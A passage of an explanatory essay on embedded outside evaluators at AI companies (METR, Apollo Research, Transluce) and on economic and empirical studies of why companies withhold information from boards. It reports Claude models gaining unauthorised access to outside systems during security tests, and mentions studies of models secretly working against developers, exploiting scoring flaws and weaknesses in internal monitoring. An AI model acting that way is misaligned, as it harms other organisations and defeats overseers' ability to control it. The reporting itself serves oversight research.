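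A few evaluators had already examined AI companies more closely from the inside. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. According to METR, one evaluator from METR and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. These visits were useful but short, and each covered only one part of the company's work.

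### Levels of access

Developers of general-purpose AI can follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for outside evaluators to have appropriate access but does not specify what that is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, January 2026) tries to define it, distinguishing how deeply evaluators can access a model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have.

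Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, meaning they send the model questions and read its answers, and receive minimal information. At AL2, they have "grey-box" access, which shows them part of the model's workings, and receive substantial information. At AL3, they have "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's parameters and internal calculations, and receive comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels correspond to the different standards of access in the Code, though those standards may change. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably fall near AL2.

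With more access, evaluators are less likely to overlook a real danger. But the company has more secrets to protect, and the evaluators need more staff and skill to use what they receive.

The three levels describe tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, whereas an embedded evaluator also studies how the company uses and supervises the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research centre GovAI and also co-written by Charnock, recommends starting with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. It argues that assessments should be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. It also argues that working on site allows stronger security, which partly answers the worry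 about secrets.

### The September pledges

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed a team of outside evaluators in the company. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), they would have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

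According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called publicly for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum welcomed these statements in its open letter of 18 September and set out conditions. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. The forum also asked each company to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

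Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is looser than Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it by ordering an ordinary outside test.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis but can require redactions.

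OpenAI instead agreed on specific questions with each of its four assessors and chose material to suit those questions. The terms for two of the assessors are detailed enough to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | A team whose members OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
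| Access | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, including versions saved during training; training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Money | Evaluators should hold no equity and not depend on Anthropic financially | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest in the company | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
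| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | METR can say whether its findings depend on redacted evidence | Statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

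The six Apollo Research staff will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone would notice it in the models' reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the general rules in Apollo's statement of norms, no one with a financial interest in an organisation may evaluate it.

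METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The subject is serious, and METR can examine the model at different stages and set its own priorities within that run. However, it cannot simply switch to a different run if it hears about something more worrying there. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

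Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different role. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might still buy it, which makes OpenAI an unusual client.

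Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and models that exploit flaws in how they are scored. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the most unusual terms. The evaluators can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The evaluators have no right to information, but any refusal will be public, which Meta's academic partners could rarely count on.

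Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. A detailed report from people who have worked on site could help the committee's members use their power to delay a release.

The public will learn less because the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that only OpenAI uses, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Transluce will have access to at least one such model.

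Anthropic and OpenAI can both still end the evaluators' access. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after a few weeks or months unless OpenAI wants to continue. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even without a fee.

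### What METR's reviewers learned at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its staff began working inside the company. METR (2026) found in May that the February report's section on the risks of AI systems automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

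The review that METR published on 20 October shows most clearly how information a company withholds from the public can change an outsider's opinion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They began before Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement and did not have that level of access. They relied only on the internal version of the August report, which contained material that Anthropic left out of the public version.

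Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

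Some examples in the internal report also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report could have found many of the same faults in its reasoning, but would have overestimated the monitoring. Access to one unredacted document therefore gave the reviewers a small but definite advantage.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it but did neither, even though the review contained strong criticism. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions. A company with a veto may still influence a review without using it, because the reviewers know about the veto while they write.

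On 5 November METR published a much deeper assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such thresholds are meant to mark when a company should take more precautions, so the disagreement matters even though both sides considered the immediate risk low.

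Readers cannot check much of the evidence that outside evaluators use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

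The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a faster race between AI companies could increase risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and nobody outside can tell which redactions serve which purpose. A right to redact any non-public information is broader than the exceptions AI Evaluator Forum would allow. METR's right to describe the redactions makes them much less misleading, but other experts still cannot examine the redacted evidence and reach a different conclusion.

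The earlier work had little redaction of this kind. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and the four companies in METR's spring pilot withheld almost nothing important without acknowledgment in the report. Better access probably explains the difference. Evaluators who see more of a company's secrets have more evidence they cannot publish, so readers have to trust them more.

METR's work also helped uncover an incident before its evaluators had read the relevant files. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that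 the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic itself says that preparing material for METR led it to discover the fourth incident. This is a stronger case of influence than most in the history of ethics boards, although Anthropic might have found the incident later without METR. The influence was on what Anthropic knew and disclosed. There is no comparable public account of an embedded evaluator's finding that stopped or delayed a model.

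### Friends, small teams and borrowed authority

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this to financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

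METR's reviews are the best reply to this concern. Its staff have twice told Anthropic in public that its reasoning was inadequate, and in November they questioned whether it had missed its own warning threshold. But an evaluator on friendly terms with a company can criticise its reasoning and still be too ready to accept its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was low in both October and November, and readers cannot see enough of the evidence to know whether a less friendly evaluator would have agreed.

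Evaluators from outside this small field would have fewer friends at AI companies but might have other ties. Anthropic has chosen Accenture, a large consultancy, as another evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI. If a significant part of that work involves Anthropic's products, the partnership would not meet AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other business. SecureBio is a third evaluator, and Anthropic is in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. Using several organisations with different ties is probably better than searching for one with none, provided that they can publish their disagreements.

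Gyges also objects that METR has too few people. In its search for incidents, Anthropic did a first scan of the 481 million transcripts, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that needed a closer look. Six evaluators cannot read that many, so they must rely on samples, software and the company's help. But METR can afford to grow, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

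A small team can accomplish more if it has a definite claim to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or refute them. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this approach. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to test, and because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

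If Cotra is right, the redactions are a larger problem than they would be in financial auditing. An auditor's signature is useful because other accountants know which rules the auditor applied. AI evaluators have no such rules and must use their judgement, and other researchers can help develop rules only if they see the evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

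The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared the evaluators, have legal powers, and a bank cannot end their work because it dislikes their findings. METR has no such protection. Anthropic would be embarrassed if it expelled the evaluators after promising them ongoing access, but Axon also broke a public promise to its ethics board, within days of a shocking event. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access, reporting or funding, and says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

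OpenAI's terms are also narrower than Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he promised, and Transluce says its access does not reach that level. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may have met its commitment under the White House Accord but not the pledge of 12 September. OpenAI's announcement mentioned only the first of these.

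He is still glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose capable evaluators and gave them important questions. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, and it would be reasonable to start with limited access while both sides work out security and procedures. The follow-up with Transluce in 2027 will be a better test of Altman's pledge than the pilot, because by then OpenAI will have less reason to describe the limits as temporary.

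### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees to explain documents and to mention problems that nobody wrote down. In early October 2026, about a month before announcing the pilots, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni over allegations that they had shared sensitive information with outsiders, including METR. The company said on 9 October that an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

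The researchers deny misconduct and say that working with external safety groups was part of their jobs. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests above safety. Both sides could be partly right. A company has to control who shares its secrets, even with trusted evaluators, but a researcher whose job includes such contacts may reasonably believe he has permission to share them. The two public statements don't establish whether the three broke a clear rule.

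Whoever was right, the fear that the three reported among their former colleagues could also limit what evaluators learn, because frightened employees may answer precise questions without volunteering anything more. Formal agreements could reduce this risk by specifying which conversations OpenAI permits.

Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, if an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that evaluators can obtain only by talking to its staff. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot reveal what the employee said.

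## A model of why companies withhold information from outsiders

An economic model of company boards gives a reason to expect companies to tell less to outsiders who have more power, because a manager risks more by informing people who can easily interfere. METR's evaluators cannot stop anything at Anthropic, yet they see almost as much as the company's own risk team. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but one director said the board learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. The two companies differ in many ways, so this contrast proves little.

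### Friendly boards

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board of directors that both advises and monitors the manager. Monitoring, in the model, means taking over a decision when the manager's favourite project is not the best one for shareholders. The manager likes advice because it makes the company more valuable, but dislikes monitoring because it means losing control. The board does both jobs better when it is well informed, and it depends on the manager for much of its information.

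The shareholders move first and choose how independent the board will be. The manager then learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the board. Next, the board tries to take control of the decision. If it fails, the manager decides and the board can only advise. Directors have little time, so without the manager's information they do not know which options to investigate and cannot give useful advice. "Independent" here means only that a director finds it easier to oppose the manager than an executive on the board would, since the executive has a career to protect.

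The manager tells the board when

(V₀ − V₁) + I × V₁ × (V₁ − b) ≥ 0.

V₀ is the manager's uncertainty about the best project without informed advice from the board, and V₁ is the smaller uncertainty that remains after receiving that advice. Some uncertainty remains because the board wants a different project from the manager and keeps its advice vague to influence the choice. I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and b is the value the manager places on keeping control.

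The first bracket is the benefit of better advice, and the rest is the effect of closer monitoring. Informing the board raises its chance of taking over by I × V₁. If it takes over, the manager loses b but gains V₁, because an informed board chooses without the remaining uncertainty. When b is larger than V₁, each increase in independence makes disclosure less attractive, and above a certain level the manager tells the board nothing.

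Shareholders may therefore do better with a less independent board. Adams and Ferreira find that this depends on how much the manager values control. A manager who cares little about control will share information even with a fully independent board. If the manager values it moderately, shareholders should give up some of the board's independence so that the manager keeps sharing information. A manager who values control very highly would share information only with a board that has little independence, so shareholders may prefer an independent board even though it knows less.

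This advice is about what benefits shareholders. The model does not count harm to people outside the company, and preventing that harm is the main reason to have outsiders oversee AI. A friendly board could therefore be the best choice for investors but a poor one for the public. Still, the manager has the same reason to withhold information whether the board serves investors or the public.

### A launch worth ten

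In a simpler example with invented numbers, a manager values the launch of an AI model at 10, or at 12 with informed advice from the board. The board can veto the launch, and a blocked launch is worth nothing to the manager. If the board sees the test results, it will block the launch with a probability of 0.3, so disclosure is worth 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 to the manager on average. If an uninformed board approves by default, withholding the results is worth 10, so the manager withholds them.

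The break-even probability is 1/6, because 5/6 × 12 = 10. A board that would block 15% of launches hears about all of them and stops the ones it considers worst, but a stricter board that would block 30% hears about none, so it stops none. This can happen even if the manager never lies and likes the board's advice. If the advice were more valuable and raised the value of the launch to 15, the break-even probability would be 1/3, so the manager would tolerate a stricter board.

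| The board's powers and habits | Value of disclosure to the manager | Value of silence to the manager | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto; approves what it knows nothing about | 8.4 | 10 | Withhold |
| No veto | 12 | 10 | Disclose |
| Veto; blocks what it knows nothing about | 8.4 | 0 | Disclose |

If a board has no veto, the manager can ignore its advice and so tells it everything. OpenAI's briefing of its well-being council on the erotic mode fits this description, since the company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. Good access is therefore weak evidence that a company takes its advisers seriously, because the company may share information only when doing so doesn't threaten its plans.

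### Making silence expensive

One remedy is an information right that somebody can enforce. In the example, silence is worth 1.6 more than disclosure, so the expected penalty for concealment has to exceed 1.6. If the manager has a one in five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 8, which is most of the value of the launch. A right without a serious penalty or a good chance of detection will not change the manager's choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from other industries, where audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. It argues that a system meant to catch such fraud needs unusually deep access and strong penalties for misrepresentation.

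The other remedy is a rule against launching without disclosure. Silence is then worth nothing, so the manager prefers the 8.4 from disclosing. The board doesn't have to block every unexplained launch. Blocking just over 16% of them would make silence worth less than 8.4, as would a delay that reduced the launch's value to the manager by more than 16%. OpenAI's safety committee seems to use a mild version of this rule, since its chair testified that requests for more data had held up many models.

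This remedy doesn't require the board to catch anyone, but the board does have to keep its word. If the launch date arrives without the results and the directors still think the model is probably fine, they will be tempted to approve it. A manager who expects them to give in will stay silent. A rule in the company's charter or in a contract is more credible than a board resolution, because the directors cannot drop it under pressure on launch day.

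Both remedies also require a definition of disclosure. A manager could hand over a well-written monitoring policy but withhold the logs that record whether anyone follows it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors without operational or technical information can judge how a company designed its controls but not whether they work. If the policy document alone would satisfy the disclosure rule, the manager has the same incentive to withhold the logs as before.

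### Reading silence as bad news

Two economists showed in 1981 that outsiders can sometimes get full disclosure without a rule requiring it, if they assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says only that a box holds at least six apples, a buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so to get a higher price. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box is empty if the seller says nothing about it. Every seller with apples in the box therefore does best to state the exact number.

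Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. A company with good safety results would likewise show them to a sceptical board. A company with middling results would then show those, so that the board did not take them for poor ones. Eventually only companies with the worst results would stay silent, and the board would know this. But the board must be willing to act on that conclusion. Apple buyers automatically pay less for a box they distrust, whereas a board that approves by default does not penalise a company for withholding its results.

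The argument also fails if the board cannot tell that information is missing. Milgrom points out that his result assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts that would not hurt the company's earnings if released. One answer in this line of research is that investors do not know whether the manager has any news.

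Suppose 30% of AI models have a dangerous flaw that a test would always find, and companies run the test on half of them. If companies report only good results, a board that hears nothing can't tell whether the model was untested or failed, and should put the chance of a flaw at about 46%. If the board also knew that the company had run the test, it could be certain of the flaw. A fixed list of required tests would help more than a general duty to be open, because the board would notice a missing result.

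The public faces the same uncertainty. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 AI companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Outsiders may not know whether the other nine found something bad or did not look. Companies disclosed more about what their models can do, which helps sell them.

Limited attention is another obstacle. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer takes this into account but still never sees the rest. A board that meets twice a year has the same problem unless it chooses which results to examine.

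The information must also be easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers. Many statements about AI safety are closer to the doctor's claim. When nobody can verify a product's quality in advance, Grossman suggests a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product breaks down. A company could similarly agree to withdraw a model after a specified kind of incident, though that would be little use against irreversible harm.

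Finally, people may not be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a disclosure game in a laboratory. Those with information revealed good news and held back bad news, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. An adviser rarely gets such feedback, because it may take years to learn what a company left out, and the adviser may never find out.

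### The price of publicity

A manager may also stay silent because a disclosure would reach competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has found a real danger. A public warning lets others protect themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose, so they withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but it can make the competitor more likely to speed up after each one.

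Confidentiality makes sharing information less risky for a company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies will be more open with reviewers who agree to keep their findings private. GovAI likewise expects developers to host embedded assessors more willingly if the public learns less, but notes that under complete secrecy nobody outside could press the company to fix a serious problem. A right to publish therefore works somewhat like a veto in the friendly-boards model, because it gives outsiders power over the company, and the company may respond by telling them less. These are expectations, since neither work measured how much companies withhold from reviewers who can publish.

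### Resignation as a sanction

An adviser who has no veto and may not publish can still leave. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) distinguishes between two responses to an organisation that is getting worse, exit (leaving it) and voice (speaking up to change it). A dissatisfied customer usually finds it easier to leave than to complain, but an adviser's job is to speak up, and leaving means giving up the access that made the advice worth hearing.

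An adviser's threat to resign can make a company listen. Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, assumes that exit harms the organisation and that leaders can prevent it by changing their policy. Members who have worked to gain a say then receive a share of the benefit from avoiding exit. Suppose a resignation would do a company 3 units of harm. The company should follow the advice if doing so would cause 2 units of harm, but accept the resignation if it would cause 5. The threat of resignation therefore works better for small requests than for large ones.

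A threat to resign works only if the departure would be public and damaging to the company, as the joint resignation from Axon's board was. A company can easily replace one unknown member of a large board. The people who leave are also likely to be the most critical, so the company may end up with a friendlier board.

The risk of resignation also affects what the manager tells advisers. In the example, a board without a veto learns everything because disclosure is worth 12 and silence 10. If telling the advisers carries a one in four chance of a public resignation that would reduce the company's payoff by 8, the expected loss is 2, and disclosure is worth no more than silence. The manager might then withhold a controversial plan even from a board with no formal power.

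Advisers can prevent some of this withholding by choosing what they would resign over. Threatening to leave whenever the company rejects their advice gives the manager a reason not to ask for it. But if they would resign only over concealment, the manager risks more by hiding a plan than by disclosing it. The company has to believe that they would leave if it hid something and stay if it rejected their advice, and advisers may find it hard to stay when they consider the plan dangerous.

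### Managers who want limits and staff who talk

The example assumes that the manager values every launch equally, including those the board would block, but some managers would be glad to have a bad launch stopped. If the launches that an informed board would block are worth nothing to the manager either, silence is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the manager discloses to get 8.4. The manager withholds only if those launches are worth more than about 4.7. Similarly, in Adams and Ferreira's formula, the manager informs even a fully independent board when b is smaller than V₁.

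AI companies do not necessarily hide things from their overseers. Some founders say they fear what they are building, and Anthropic's founders helped create a trust that elects directors. But a manager who sincerely wants limits when there is little pressure may feel differently a week before a competitor's launch. Managers give better evidence that they want limits by agreeing to a disclosure rule in advance than by being open when they have nothing awkward to report.

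A company may also want outside approval because customers or regulators value it. If approval by an informed board added 3 to the value of the launch, disclosure would be worth 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, and the manager would accept the risk of a veto. This incentive exists only if customers or regulators can tell an informed board from an uninformed one. Otherwise, the manager can withhold information and still use the board's name.

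Employees can tell the board what the manager withholds, as OpenAI's executives did in 2023. But leaks alone do not make a manager more open. If the board treats a leaked launch as though the manager had disclosed it, the manager loses nothing by trying to hide it. Disclosure becomes the manager's better choice only if the board also punishes concealment. If the board blocks every launch it finds the manager has hidden, disclosure is better when the probability of a leak is above 16%. A manager who fears leaks might instead tell fewer employees, which would leave staff less able to notice problems.

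These claims are hard to test directly because outsiders seldom know what a board was not told, though Adams (2009) surveyed directors about what their chief executives share. In the model, the best kind of board depends on whether the board has a second source of information. When the manager is almost the only person who knows the facts, Adams and Ferreira find that shareholders should always choose a board the manager will talk to. When the board can often learn the facts elsewhere, shareholders may do better with a fully independent board, even if the manager stops talking to it. Embedded evaluators could be that second source if they can report to a body with a veto, as Transluce can to OpenAI's safety committee.

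## Studies of outside members on company boards and medical committees

If outsiders' usefulness depends on what they know, adding them to a board should help a company that is easy to understand but could harm one that is not. Economists can test this on thousands of companies, because large firms have had outside directors for decades. Medicine offers two more comparisons. American rules reserve a seat for an outsider on the committees that approve research on people, and the outside experts who monitor drug trials see results that the drug's maker does not.

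### A law that forced companies to add outsiders

Companies normally choose their own directors, so a correlation between outside directors and profits may only reflect which companies wanted outsiders. A law requiring outside directors can help researchers separate the directors' effect from that choice. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed American companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees, which oversee the accounts. The stock exchanges then required an independent majority on the whole board. Some companies already complied, but the rest had to add outsiders regardless of how well they were doing.

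*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) uses this difference to estimate how outside directors affect company performance. The numbers below come from a 2007 draft of the paper and may differ from those in the published article. The draft covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, of which 36% did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000.

Duchin and colleagues first measured how much the rules changed boards. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of outsiders rose by 11.3 percentage points more at companies that had not complied than at those that had. They then related changes in performance to this forced part of the increase and ignored changes that boards had made for their own reasons. For example, if profitability rose by 1.13 points more at the companies that had not complied, they would attribute one point of profitability to every ten points added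 to outsiders' share of the board.

Duchin and colleagues also measured how hard it was to learn about each company, using stock market analysts' forecasts. They counted a company as easy to learn about if many analysts followed it, agreed with one another and predicted its earnings accurately.

Adding outside board members had no clear effect on performance across all companies. When companies were grouped by how hard it was to get information about them, adding outsiders greatly improved performance in some groups and greatly worsened it in others, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

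| Effect of a ten-point rise in outsiders' share of the board | Information is cheap | Information is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Market value relative to assets | 19% higher | 31% lower |
| Shareholders' return over the period | 88 points higher | 69 points lower |

The pattern fits the friendly-boards model's premise that directors who know little are of little help, although here they know little because the company is complex, not because a manager withholds information. But the effects are suspiciously large. The average board had ten members, so a ten-point rise means replacing one insider with one outsider. It is hard to believe that a single director typically adds a fifth to a company's market value or removes almost a third of it.

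The method also assumes that the two groups of companies would have developed alike without the rules. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, point out that companies with few outsiders had chosen to have few, probably because of other traits. Atanasov and Black (2021), in *The Trouble with Instruments*, tested the assumption on Duchin and colleagues' data. When they compared only similar companies, failing to comply in advance no longer predicted a clear rise in outsiders, so the first step of the method failed. They also found that the groups were already developing differently before the law. Duchin and colleagues had responded to an earlier version of *The Trouble with Instruments* in 2015, but the objection concerns an assumption on which the design depends. Their result is best treated as plausible but with weak causal support.

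The table does not justify keeping outsiders off an AI laboratory's board, although a literal reading would suggest it, because such a laboratory is about as hard to understand as a company can be. Analysts' forecasts measure what people can learn about a company's earnings from outside, whereas a company can give its directors documents, staff time and access to its systems. If the finding holds at all, it supports giving outsiders information along with their seats.

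### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Stock exchange rules define independence mainly by the absence of employment, business and family ties, and take less account of who brought a director onto the board. To measure this, *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) counts the directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. It calls these directors co-opted, on the reasoning that chief executives influence nominations and that new directors may feel some loyalty in return.

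The study's sample contains about 19,000 yearly observations of the 1,500 or so largest listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent in the usual sense, but 47% of all directors were co-opted, meaning that they owed their seats to the chief executive they supervised. The two measures were almost unrelated, so a board could easily look independent while consisting largely of co-opted directors.

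Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares do badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link weakened by almost two-thirds when co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, rose by one standard deviation, or about three directors on a board of ten. The same increase was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive (about $345,000 a year) and slightly more investment in buildings and equipment. The usual measure of board independence explained little of this. Independent directors who were there before the chief executive arrived were associated with closer supervision, while those who joined later behaved much like insiders.

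Some of these results are firmer than others. Coles and colleagues could not observe most dismissals, since companies tend to present them as voluntary, so they counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, including any who left for a better job. The link with investment disappeared when they compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time. Successful chief executives also stay longer and so acquire more co-opted directors, though the main results held after an adjustment for length of service.

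Coles and colleagues also used the 2002 rules to separate cause from selection. Companies without an independent majority mostly complied by appointing new independent directors, and anyone appointed after the chief executive counts as co-opted. A reform meant to make boards more independent of management therefore increased co-option at the companies it affected most. This method gave broadly similar results. But Atanasov and Black found the same problems in other papers that relied on these rules, so the doubt probably extends to this test.

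Researchers disagree about whether co-option is always harmful. According to Miah (2025), co-opted boards shield managers from outside discipline and contribute to higher pay for managers and poorer results. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links such boards to more innovation, because managers who don't fear for their jobs can take risks. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes both lines of research. A board's tolerance for failed experiments may help a drug company produce patents, but it is a concern at an AI company, where managers might take risks with other people's safety.

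The measure works badly at companies that their founders still run, because nobody joined the board before the chief executive. At Anthropic, it would count every director chosen by the trustees as co-opted, although the trustees exist so that management does not choose those directors. It would also count Paul Christiano at OpenAI as co-opted, despite his public criticism of the industry. An AI company could provide better evidence of what Coles and colleagues wanted to measure by publishing who proposed each outsider and who could have refused the appointment.

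### Recorded votes in China

Directors usually debate in private, and American companies do not publish how each one voted. Since 2004, however, listed Chinese companies have had to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, along with the director's name and reasons. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers every such case up to 2012, a total of 859 proposals.

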